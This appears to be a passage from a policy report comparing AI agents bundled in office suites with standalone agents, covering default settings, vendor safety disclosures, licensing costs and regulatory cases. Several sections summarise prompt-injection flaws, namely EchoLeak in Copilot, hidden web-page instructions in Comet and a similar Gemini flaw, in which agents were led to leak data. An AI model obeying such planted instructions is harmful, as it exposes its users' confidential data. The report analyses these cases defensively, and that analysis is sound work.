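Large organisations can write their own rules for agents. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the bank Bradesco sorts AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination determines the project's risk level and controls. Large organisations can also be slow to approve projects. The same article reports that Amazon's cloud business interviewed 154 executives and found that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval.

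In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better approval and control of AI, compared with 70% of larger ones. The larger companies may have stronger controls, or may just be more satisfied with the ones they have. Both groups are big companies, so the comparison doesn't cover small ones.

Small firms that keep the default settings are almost absent from the evidence. EMA excluded organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and ShareGate's respondents were mostly from medium-sized and large ones. AvePoint's sample included organisations with as few as 50 employees, but its headline figures combine all sizes.

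Restricted Content Discovery, labels and data-loss rules all depend on somebody at the firm deciding which files are sensitive, whereas automatic MFA does not. In 2026 Microsoft added security features to its suites, including the Business plans for smaller customers. It told administrators to review and configure the new policies (Microsoft, 2026), so a firm that never looks at its settings will miss part of the benefit.

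Small firms have the advantage of having less to clean up. The owner of a ten-person firm may know what is in every shared folder and could check them all in an afternoon. Whether she does probably depends on whether anyone tells her that Copilot can search them.

### About 200 notices in four weeks

Microsoft tells administrators about changes through notices in its Message Center. cloudscout.one's *2025 CW 45 Microsoft 365 Message Center changes* (2025), a weekly list, records 33 new notices and 25 changed ones for 3 to 9 November 2025. The lists for the next three weeks bring the total to 111 new notices and 90 changed ones. An administrator who spent five minutes on each would need almost 17 hours.

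That month wasn't unusually busy. In the first full week of February 2026, cloudscout.one's *2026 CW 06 Microsoft 365 Message Center changes* (2026) listed 30 of each. The lists include only common notices, so some tenants receive more. Jain (2026), writing for ChangePilot, which sells help with these changes, says large tenants receive over 2,500 a year, or about ten every working day.

An opt-out protects a firm only if somebody there learns of it in time. Most of the notices have nothing to do with agents, so an administrator has to pick out the few that do. Office 365 for IT Pros (2026) observed that many administrators don't read the notices, and that some notices have misleading titles or explain the change badly.

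Microsoft changed its Message center in April 2026. Notices now have short summaries, but they also include launch-day announcements "instead of early notifications" (Microsoft, *What's new in Message center*), which leaves firms less time to prepare. But Microsoft (2026) also introduced three release groups, Frontier, Standard and Deferred, so a cautious firm can choose to receive some changes later.

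Some changes undo administrators' earlier work. During the preview of Copilot in SharePoint, administrators could exclude chosen sites or the whole tenant. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft plans to enable Copilot in SharePoint on all sites*, reported that Microsoft would stop applying those exclusions after 1 November 2026. In late September, Microsoft had mentioned this only in its documentation. An administrator who had excluded a personnel site, for example, would have had to find the notice there and then block the site again with a different tool.

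## Are agents in suites better protected than standalone ones?

Nobody seems to have tested bundled and standalone agents side by side, so the available evidence is what vendors have published about their safeguards and what happened when someone found a flaw. The published documents show little overall difference between the two kinds of agent. The flaws show that a suite vendor can fix every customer's agent at once, but that the fix may take months.

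### What the AI Agent Index measured

Staufer and colleagues searched public documents and developers' replies up to 31 December 2025 for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. Eight concern safety: guardrails (limits on what an agent will accept or do), sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, the developer's own test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, a way to report flaws, and known incidents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items, eight per agent.

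| Type of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Seven of the 13 enterprise products let customers set up guardrails but described no sandboxing. The four agents with their own published safety evaluations, known as system cards, were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

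In these figures, "enterprise" means a platform for automating business tasks, however the customer got it, so the figures don't show that agents in work suites are the worst documented. The group includes Zapier and n8n, which connect programs from many companies, and OpenAI's AgentKit, all of which a firm has to choose separately. Gemini, which comes with Google Workspace, is in the chat group. Staufer and colleagues also chose to examine Copilot Studio rather than focus on ready-made agents such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

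Two of the eight fields are also odd measures of safety. Benchmark scores mostly measure how capable an agent is. The incidents field is blank for an agent with no known incidents, which makes it look less transparent than one with a published flaw. These two fields account for about 43 of the 135 gaps.

### Sorting the 30 agents by delivery route

The AI Agent Index website describes all 30 products and gives prices for most, which is enough for a rough re-sorting.

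| How a customer gets the agent | Products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| With a subscription to a set of work applications | Gemini, SAP's Joule Agents | 2 |
| Built on or added to a business platform the firm already uses | Microsoft's Copilot Agents, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Salesforce's Agentforce, ServiceNow's AI Agents, HubSpot's Breeze Agents | 5 |
| Chosen separately, as a business platform | Browser Use, Glean, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, n8n, OpenAI's Agent Builder, Writer's Action Agent, Zapier Agents | 7 |
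| Chosen separately, as a chat application or browser | Claude, ChatGPT, Comet and 13 others | 16 |

Only the first two are clearly bundled, and people can also use Gemini without Workspace. The next five are borderline because the firm still has to decide to buy or build an agent, but the agent then runs inside a platform the firm already has. Even if all seven count as suite products, the Index has more than three times as many standalone products.

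Of the eight safety fields, Gemini has two blank, Copilot Agents three, Gemini Enterprise and ServiceNow five each, and Agentforce and Joule six each. That makes 27 of 48 fields, or 56%, the same share as in the whole Index. HubSpot must have between one and six blanks, since only Claude Code had none, every product had at least one field filled, and just two products had only one filled. The suite group is therefore missing between 50% and 59% of its safety information, and the 23 standalone products are missing between 55% and 58%.

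The standalone group is very mixed. Products such as Claude Code, from AI companies that publish long safety reports, lower the group's average share of missing fields. Among business platforms alone, the five suite products other than HubSpot's lack 25 of 40 fields (63%), while Zapier, watsonx and OpenAI's Agent Builder lack 18 of 24 (75%). A firm that picks a product like Claude Code may get better documentation than its suite vendor provides, but a firm that picks an automation platform probably won't. With so few products, one or two different entries could change this result.

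Microsoft's total of three blanks is also too low for the agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. In the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, the evidence on evaluated risks, internal testing, outside testing and known flaws is all about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the ready-made product. Without that evidence, the Copilot Studio agents would have seven blanks. Microsoft appears to have documented its bundled agent better than the tool for building new ones.

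The paper reports 227 blanks across all 1,350 fields, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198. Because the totals aren't exact, a gap of a few percentage points between two groups means very little.

### Undocumented safeguards and absent ones

In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something didn't exist. Nearly all the gaps are of the first kind, but the *Zapier Agents* entry includes one of the second. Zapier pays researchers who report flaws in its products, but its rules exclude the website where its agents run.

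Some of the undocumented safeguards do exist. The Index has nothing on how Salesforce tested Agentforce, but Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published eight months before the Index's cutoff, describes design reviews and penetration testing (in which specialists try to break in) "specifically for Agentforce". Staufer and colleagues may have missed the report or judged it too general.

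The Index also lists no guardrails for Copilot Studio, but Microsoft describes several, including one that makes users prove their identity before an agent can use a connector on their behalf. This safeguard applies only if an administrator requires it, so it may not be in force.

Suite vendors also publish other disclosures. Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio describes the product's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and Microsoft has explained how the product's controls address ten risks on a widely used list for agents. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* names three outside frameworks for its security controls. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* covers signed labels for AI-generated images, among other measures, but such labels don't prevent an agent from sending the wrong file. A buyer comparing two agents would learn more from test results, such as how often each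 one obeyed a hidden instruction, than from lists of controls.

Staufer and colleagues gave vendors four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded. The remaining blanks, more of which vendors could have filled in, therefore reflect a lack of disclosure, much like the low maturity scores that Telukunta and colleagues gave companies that hadn't described their controls.

Where the Index does describe safeguards, neither route has consistently better defaults:

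- **Gemini Enterprise** screens prompts and responses for prompt injection and, in its default mode, blocks what it detects, according to the AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* entry. But it doesn't require a user's approval for any type of decision.
- **HubSpot's agents** need approval for their actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.
- **Claude Code**, a standalone agent, can only read files until the user approves an edit or a command. The user has to turn on its sandbox.
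- **OpenAI's Agent Builder**, also standalone, runs code in a sandbox, but its guardrails are a component that the customer has to add, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry.
- **IBM's watsonx Orchestrate** enforces some guardrails automatically, but the AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* entry notes that there seems to be no way to stop an agent once it is running.

### Two faults in Copilot

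In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Using a form of prompt injection, an attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email and get Copilot to pass on confidential data, without the employee clicking anything. Any data Copilot could draw on for that employee was at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability.

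Copilot's default settings exposed customers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, so a firm that had changed nothing was vulnerable. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, about four months after it was reported, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Information Security Buzz noted that Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft said attackers hadn't accessed any customer's data.

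Because the safeguard was bundled, every firm got the EchoLeak repair without having to act, but none could have known before then that it needed one. Keeping the flaw secret made sense because publishing it early would have helped attackers, but it also left cautious administrators with no reason to restrict Copilot during those four months.

The second fault undermined a safeguard that customers had set up themselves. Copilot's chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even at firms with a rule to prevent this. Microsoft recorded the problem on 21 January 2026 and began sending out a fix in early February. It said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

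The harm was probably limited, because the emails were in the user's own mailbox. But a firm may label an email to keep it out of an AI system, whoever is asking. Such a firm had labelled its messages and written the rule, so any survey would have counted it as protected. Yet the protection didn't work in those two folders, and the firm couldn't fix it.

### Comet

The AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. At first it was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month and some on cheaper plans, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. Far fewer people could therefore have been exposed than with Copilot. But each of them could have had a lot to lose, because the agent acts on websites where the user is already signed in. These can include email, banking and company applications, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's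 BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes inherent in AI browser agents*. If an employee opened her work mailbox in Comet, a flaw in the standalone agent could expose data in her firm's suite.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that text on a web page could give instructions to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave says it told Perplexity on 25 July and that Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, but when Brave tested again after publishing its findings on 20 August, it found that Perplexity had still not fully fixed it. Guardio, a security company, also reported weaknesses that summer. Both companies were describing their own tests, not thefts from users.

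Users could do little about the flaw except stop using the agent or keep it away from sensitive accounts. They also had few other safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found no sandboxing for Comet and no published safety test results, and the agent carried out tasks without asking for approval.

Later in 2025 Perplexity introduced BrowseSafe, a filter that checks web pages for hidden instructions. In Perplexity's own tests it was right more than 90% of the time and caused little delay. This is an improvement, but the filter will still miss some attacks, and an attacker can try many pages. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry records a separate concern about a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

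### Does central repair make up for wider exposure?

A vendor that hosts its customers' software can repair a flaw without waiting for each customer to act. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni discovered a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Someone who hadn't signed in could impersonate a user and take actions in that person's name. The flaw affected ServiceNow's agents and scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. CyberScoop reported that on 30 October ServiceNow repaired most of the copies it hosted. Customers who ran the software themselves received a patch to install.

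| Flaw | Who was exposed | Who had to act | Time to repair | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Firms using Copilot as it arrived | Microsoft | About four months from the report | None, according to Microsoft |
| Confidential emails | Firms relying on labels to keep Copilot out of email | Microsoft | About two weeks from detection until the fix began to go out | No unauthorised access, according to Microsoft |
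| ServiceNow | Firms using the affected versions | ServiceNow, or the customer if it ran its own copy | Under a month for most hosted copies; otherwise up to the customer | No evidence of any, according to ServiceNow |
| Comet | Early subscribers | Perplexity | Two days to a first repair, 19 to an apparent one, which was still incomplete | None in the researchers' reports |

ServiceNow's customers had the same flaw in the same product, but some got the repair automatically and others had to install it. Automatic repair comes from the vendor running the software, so an agent doesn't have to be in a suite to get it. A standalone agent that runs in its maker's cloud can also be repaired automatically, while users of OpenClaw, which runs on their own computers, have to install each update.

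A vendor has to make a repair and then get it to customers, and central hosting shortens only the second step. Distribution was the main problem with the Slammer worm. Microsoft could easily distribute its repair for EchoLeak, but took about four months to produce it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, one shared product repaired in two days led to 100 firm-days of damage, compared with 1,000 for ten products that each took 20 days to repair. If the shared product took 120 days, about as long as the EchoLeak repair took, the damage would be 6,000 firm-days. The shared product leads to less damage than the ten products only if its vendor repairs it in fewer than 20 days.

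This calculation assumes that attackers exploit the flaw the whole time, but nobody has shown that they ever exploited EchoLeak. While only Aim Labs and Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, the danger was that somebody else would find it. Comet's users faced a different danger, because Brave's description was public while the agent was still partly vulnerable.

For a small firm, the suite pattern is probably better because nobody there has to read about the flaw, understand it or install anything. For insurers and regulators it looks worse, because EchoLeak, unlike the Comet flaw, could have affected a large share of the world's offices in the same week. These cases don't show that standalone flaws last longer in general. Perplexity made its first repair far sooner than Microsoft did, and the problem lingered because prompt injection is hard to fix, which is just as true of Copilot. *Breaking down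 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and warns that the danger arises in any system that combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Most useful office agents have all three, whether they are standalone or part of a suite.

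### Why incident counts can't settle the question

Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents. Regrouped by delivery route, the eight comprise three of the seven suite products (43%) and five of the 23 standalone ones (22%). The suite rate is about twice as high, but the difference could be due to chance, since randomly distributing the eight among the 30 agents would put three or more in the suite group about a quarter of the time.

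The eight cases also differ in kind, though a count weights them equally. The Claude Code case was a spying campaign in which attackers used the agent as a tool, rather than a flaw that exposed the agent's own users. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry describes the ServiceNow case as "risk research, not an incident report". In the Gemini Enterprise case, researchers reported a flaw similar to EchoLeak to Google in June 2025.

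Some products are used far more than others. Copilot has so many users that even a rare fault will affect somebody, so a fair comparison would divide incidents by the number of users or tasks. Vendors seldom publish either number for their agents.

Researchers also examine some products more closely than others. Finding a flaw in Copilot brings more attention than finding one in an obscure automation tool, and many vendors pay for reports. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a programme for reporting flaws. The Index lists no known incidents for Zapier, but Zapier excludes its agents from its rewards for reporting flaws, which gives researchers less reason to examine them.

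Even when researchers find a flaw, the public may not hear of it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ greatly in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI. Central repair could make this worse, because a vendor can fix its own servers without announcing anything, whereas it must tell customers about a patch they have to install. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a public reference number although customers had nothing to install. Another vendor might not have done so, and its security record would look better as a result.

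These effects multiply:

reported flaws = actual flaws × share found × share disclosed.

Suppose a suite's agent has 20 flaws, researchers find half of them, and the vendor discloses 80% of those, so the public hears of eight. A standalone agent has 40 flaws, but researchers find only 10% of them and the vendor discloses half of those, so the public hears of two. Judged by public reports, the standalone agent would look safer even though it has twice as many flaws. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the suite look safer than it is.

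A direct test would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give a bundled and a standalone agent the same mailbox, permissions and tasks, plant the same harmless hidden instructions, and count how often each agent followed them. They could run the test with each product's default settings, then again after an administrator had spent a day adjusting them. The difference between the two runs would show how much of each agent's protection depends on the customer. Staufer and colleagues ran no such experiments because their purpose was to record what developers had made public.

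## What makes a vendor choose a safer default?

Safer defaults can reduce a vendor's revenue, because it can no longer sell a safeguard as an extra once every customer has it, and leaving an agent off loses some of the use it could charge for. Vendors have still chosen safer defaults several times, and a break-in and a public outcry help to explain two of the best-documented cases. Regulators have also begun to apply competition and consumer law to AI in office software, though they have mostly focused on customers' choice rather than their safety.

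### Which safeguards cost extra

Microsoft's admin center already lists the agents in a tenant, and according to the licensing consultancy Redress Compliance, a free tier of Microsoft's agent controls includes audit logs for everyone. Microsoft charges for much of the rest. Agent 365, which went on general sale on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026), costs $15 per user per month. It adds agents from other companies to the inventory and lets administrators apply network rules, such as keeping an agent to approved websites. Microsoft also released previews of tools for finding and blocking OpenClaw on employees' Windows computers, and for listing agents that a firm runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

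A firm needs an Agent 365 licence for each person who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses them to do work. The cost of safeguards therefore grows with the number of people using agents, so a vendor that turns agents on by default enlarges the market for its own controls.

Microsoft also sells Agent 365 as part of a plan called E7, together with three other products. SAMexpert, another licensing consultancy, lists these prices, in force since July 2026:

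| Product | Price per user per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 | Office programs, security and compliance tools |
| Copilot | $30 | The AI assistant |
| Entra Suite | $12 | Rules on who has access to what |
| Agent 365 | $15 | Inventory, monitoring and control of agents |
| All four, bought separately | $117 | |
| E7 | $99 | All four |

Suppose a firm of 200 people, all of whom use agents, wants an agent inventory, logging and access rules. It already has E5, which includes Microsoft's premium logs, so it needs Agent 365 for the inventory and the Entra Suite for the access rules. At list prices, the two together cost $27 per person per month, or $64,800 a year for the whole firm. The amount it actually pays depends on whether it has already bought Copilot for everyone.

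| What the firm has now | What it adds | Extra per user per month | Extra per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Agent 365 only | $15 | $36,000 |
| E5 | Agent 365 and Entra Suite | $27 | $64,800 |
| E5 | E7, which includes Copilot | $39 | $93,600 |
| E5 and Copilot | E7 | $9 | $21,600 |

The firm with Copilot gets both safeguards for a third of what the firm without it pays. It would also pay less for E7 than for Agent 365 alone. The firm without Copilot could move up to E7 for another $28,800 and get Copilot too, which would normally cost it $72,000. These prices encourage a firm buying safeguards to adopt more agents, so its coverage and its number of agents may rise together.

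A firm can reduce the cost by limiting who uses agents. If only 40 of the 200 people use them, Agent 365 costs $7,200 a year. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, recommends that most organisations start with a small group of heavy AI users and wait before buying E7 more widely. It calls E7 "a significant tax" on top of E5's price.

Some vendors also charge for agents by usage. Redress Compliance says that each reasoning step or tool call counts as a billable action, and that its clients' agents used 20% to 40% more than the clients had paid for in advance. These vendors earn a little less whenever an approval step or spending limit stops an agent.

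Google charges for control differently. According to the company, only Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and some education editions include switches for turning Gemini off in individual programs. A business on a cheaper edition gets Gemini switched on, but would have to upgrade to turn it off in Drive while keeping it on in Gmail.

There is a reasonable case for charging. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and a firm without agents has no reason to pay for controlling them. The $15 price also gives Microsoft a reason to build controls for its rivals' agents, which it would otherwise have little interest in protecting. Removing the price may achieve little if customers still have to act, as the history of MFA shows. But charging separately fails to reach the firms that most need help, because a firm that hasn't noticed its agents won't buy a tool to manage them.

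Microsoft (2025) also announced that it would extend some safeguards to cheaper plans. E3 plans would get stronger protection against malicious email, and Business Basic and Business Standard, which small firms use, would get checks on dangerous links. At the same time, it announced that prices for its suites would rise from 1 July 2026. Customers therefore pay for these protections, but a small firm gets the link checks without knowing that it needs them. This resembles Varian's idea of including defences in the subscription.

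### How a break-in made logs free

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users of the company's email service. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that they entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The review was produced by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government-appointed panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

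The State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did. Its security team had set up an alert based on a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence. The alert went off on 16 June, and the department contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft then found 21 more affected organisations.

One customer's paid safeguard had therefore helped 21 others. An organisation deciding whether to buy the log would have weighed the risk to its own email, not to other customers. When a safeguard protects people other than the buyer, too few customers will pay for it, which is an argument for including it in every plan.

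That July, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that customers on the standard plan would get the detailed email logs and more than 30 other kinds of log at no extra cost from September. Microsoft would also keep standard logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Premium customers still got longer storage and some extra analysis.

CISA had also asked Microsoft for the change before the break-in. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, said in the same announcement that CISA had been working with Microsoft on it for over a year. The break-in probably made the request much harder to refuse. The US government was also a large customer, so Microsoft had commercial as well as political reasons to agree.

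Even when the logs were free, customers still needed someone to read them. CISA published a playbook on using the new logs in January 2025, well over a year after the rollout began. The State Department's alert had been a false alarm before, so its staff had to work out that this time the activity was malicious. A ten-person firm with the same log would probably not have noticed the activity.

The Board looked beyond logs and concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". In 2021, after an outage, Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys by hand. It had no automatic system to take over, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left an inaccurate account of the likely cause on its website for six months, so customers couldn't properly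 judge their own risk.

These findings weaken the argument that customers are safer when one expert vendor handles security for all of them, because a vendor with the skill may still spend its effort elsewhere. The Board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements, and that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs.

The recommendation on logs would plainly cover a record of what an agent did. It arguably extends to an agent inventory, since a firm can't investigate an agent it doesn't know about. Access rules are harder to classify, because they prevent harm rather than help a firm detect it, and the Board didn't say that every preventive tool should be free.

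### Ten settings for more use of Copilot

Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, about 3% of its commercial seats, according to Office Watch. The number had roughly doubled by late 2026, but most customers still hadn't bought Copilot. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to get people using it and to keep those who have paid.

Microsoft's (2026) guide for administrators recommends ten settings that "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention". It advises administrators to allow web search in Copilot, pin the Copilot app to the Windows taskbar, make Microsoft's own agents such as Researcher available, and have Teams transcribe meetings so that Copilot can summarise them. It also recommends keeping Office programs on an update schedule that delivers new Copilot features promptly, and allowing users to send feedback and diagnostic data to Microsoft.

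Microsoft argues that the same settings support governance. Regular updates bring security fixes as well as features. Pinning the app gives every computer the same set-up, which is easier to manage. Meeting transcripts fall under the organisation's data-protection policies, and administrators can see from feedback where users are having trouble.

The argument about updates is strong because old software often has known flaws. Pinning could help too, if employees who see an approved assistant on the taskbar are less likely to look for an unapproved one. The argument about transcripts is weaker because, although a policy may cover a transcript, the firm now has a searchable record of a conversation it might otherwise never have written down. If the personnel department discusses a dismissal in a meeting and the confidential transcript ends up in a shared folder, Copilot can find it.

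Microsoft says that correctly configured tenants show measurable improvements in usage, engagement and satisfaction, but it gives no figures. Some of that improvement is almost automatic, since people use an app more when it is on their taskbar. None of the three measures safety, so a tenant could do well on all of them while Copilot draws on hundreds of overshared files.

The guide also conflicts with Office 365 for IT Pros' advice to start with tight limits and relax them later. An administrator following that advice might reasonably keep Researcher off until she had checked the firm's permissions, and would then fall short of Microsoft's recommended settings. The guide is only advice, but a busy administrator may assume that the settings a vendor lists as most critical are safe.

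### Windows Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can later search for anything they have seen. It isn't an agent, because it doesn't take actions, but it shows how public pressure can change the default for an AI feature built into dominant software.

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and at first planned to turn it on by default, according to TechPowerUp. Researchers who examined an early version found that it stored the user's activity in a database as plain text. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) called this database "trivially easy" to steal. Microsoft then changed its plans several times.

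| Date | What Microsoft did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | Announced Recall, for release on 18 June | The launch of a new line of PCs designed for AI |
| 7 June 2024 | Made Recall opt-in, required users to prove their identity, and added encryption | Researchers' findings and the public reaction |
| 13 June 2024 | Cancelled the wide release and promised Recall to volunteer testers first | Microsoft wanted more feedback to meet its standards for quality and security |
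| 21 August 2024 | Told testers to expect it in October | Microsoft cited its commitment to a secure product |
| 27 September 2024 | Described a redesigned version that users could remove | The need to answer the security criticisms |
| 22 November 2024 | Released it to the first testers | The redesign was ready to test, after a further delay |
| April 2025 | Released it more widely, still as an opt-in feature | The testing period had ended |

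The June changes, set out in Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), also divided control at work between administrators and employees. An administrator can stop employees' computers from saving pictures, but only the employee can turn Recall on. By contrast, most of the agents in Microsoft 365 are available by default.

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described much stronger protection than the original design. Recall would encrypt every screenshot, process the data in an isolated part of memory, and release results only after the user signed in with a face or fingerprint. A filter for passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers would be on by default. Microsoft's own specialists spent months attacking the design, and an outside company also tested it.

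The outcry led Microsoft to turn Recall off by default and to make several safeguards automatic for anyone who turned it on. The changes delayed Recall's general release by about ten months, during which nobody outside the testing programme could use it.

Critics weren't fully satisfied. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall* (2026) reported that the researcher Alexander Hagenah had built a new tool for extracting Recall's data. He said malicious software could do the same without administrator rights. The tool waits for the user to sign in and then copies what Recall has decrypted. Microsoft replied that this was expected behaviour and not a vulnerability, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*. Making Recall opt-in still limits the harm, because it stores no pictures for people who never turn it on.

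By October 2026, Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a more limited alternative to Recall. Users have to install it themselves and choose what to put in it, and it doesn't take pictures automatically, as TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported.

Public criticism may have been effective partly because of its timing. The Board had published its review about two months before the outcry, and on 3 May Microsoft had declared security its top priority. Recall was an early and embarrassing test of that promise. The criticism also came before the release, when Microsoft could withdraw the feature without disrupting customers' work.

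Customer pressure doesn't always favour safety. In 2022 it led Microsoft to suspend the macro block for a few weeks. The outcome depends on who notices the change and complains. Recall photographs everything on a computer's screen, and anyone can understand that danger. It is much harder to make people angry about an agent that respects file permissions somebody set carelessly years ago, so the Recall case probably makes public pressure look more effective than it would be in changing the defaults for office agents.

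### Competition and consumer cases

The clearest legal precedent on bundling concerns Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Microsoft included Teams in its office suites by default, and in 2023 the European Commission opened an investigation after a complaint from Slack, a rival. The Commission's preliminary view was that Microsoft had tied Teams to its dominant office programs since at least April 2019, and that this gave Teams an unfair advantage.

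In September 2025 the European Commission made a set of promises from Microsoft legally binding, without finding that Microsoft had broken competition law. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*, Microsoft must sell suites without Teams at a lower price, let customers switch to them, help rival products work with its own, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere. Most of the terms last seven years, and those on working with rivals and moving data last ten. If Microsoft breaks its promises, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first proving that it broke competition law.

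An Australian case is closer to AI, but it covers home users. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over adding Copilot to its Personal and Family plans. The Personal plan had risen from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also keep their old plan, without Copilot, at the old price, but Microsoft revealed this "Classic" plan only to people who had started to cancel.

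A vendor might prefer not to mention an opt-out because of the extra revenue. If all 2.7 million subscribers had stayed on the new yearly plans, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more each year. Australian law can remove such a gain, because the maximum penalty for a breach is at least A$50 million and can reach three times the benefit. The allegations concern what Microsoft told its customers, not whether Copilot was safe, and the case doesn't cover business plans.

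On 27 July 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consumer-law investigation into how Microsoft had presented changes to its Personal and Family plans, including the addition of Copilot. *Microsoft* (2026), published by the CMA, states that the CMA has made no finding.

The other British case matters more for employers. On 14 May the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, a legal label for a firm with lasting power in a digital market. The investigation covers Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and Copilot, and the CMA asked businesses whether bundling and default settings limit their choices. SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) reports that the regulator cited the shift towards agents in familiar workplace tools as one of the changes in the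 industry.

The CMA proposed on 16 October to give Microsoft strategic market status, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* puts the deadline for a final decision in February 2027. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* explains that the status would allow the CMA to write binding rules for Microsoft's conduct. Those rules could in principle cover how Microsoft turns agents on, but the status alone wouldn't change any default.

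### Would unbundling make agents safer?

If a regulator applied the Teams remedy to Copilot, Microsoft would have to offer each suite without AI features at a lower price. Buying an AI agent would then be a separate decision, which would restore the natural point for a security review, and a specialist with a safer agent could compete on more equal terms.

Neither benefit is certain. A firm may choose the cheaper suite to save money, and its employees may then install agents of their own. The earlier exposure formula gives a rough idea of when this would backfire. Take an invented firm with 500 bundled agents, safeguards that cover 95% of them, and protection that prevents 70% of the harm. Its exposure is

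500 × *h* × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3] = 167.5*h*.

If the firm drops the bundled agents and employees set up unprotected ones that are equally dangerous, total harm falls only if fewer than 168 employees, about one in three, do so. If the unapproved agents are twice as dangerous, the limit is 83 employees, about one in six. The firm could stay below either limit by enforcing a ban, but might not without enforcement.

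Rules that help rivals connect to the suite would also have mixed effects. A standalone agent that works fully with Outlook and SharePoint is more useful, but it gives an attacker another way to reach the same files. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring the suite's safeguards to work with rival agents too, so that those agents obey its confidentiality labels and write to its logs. The Teams commitments were a remedy for weak competition, and none of their main terms sets a security standard.

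Unbundling could discourage some safeguards. When Microsoft adds protection to a cheaper plan, rival security vendors lose business. If a regulator also treated that as unfair bundling, small firms might again have to choose and buy the protection themselves. The Teams commitments don't go that far, but a rule that separated an agent from a suite would need to leave its safeguards in place.

The remedy may also come late. The Commission believed the tying of Teams began in April 2019, and the commitments became binding more than six years later. If a case about agents took as long, firms would have built much of their work around the agents before they got a real choice.

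Requiring disclosure is a narrower remedy that could help sooner. The ACCC's complaint is that customers didn't learn of an option that already existed. For business software, a rule might require vendors to tell administrators, before adding an agent, what it can read and do and how to decline it. This would improve choice and safety, but only at firms where administrators read the notice.

### Advice on agents, and what is binding

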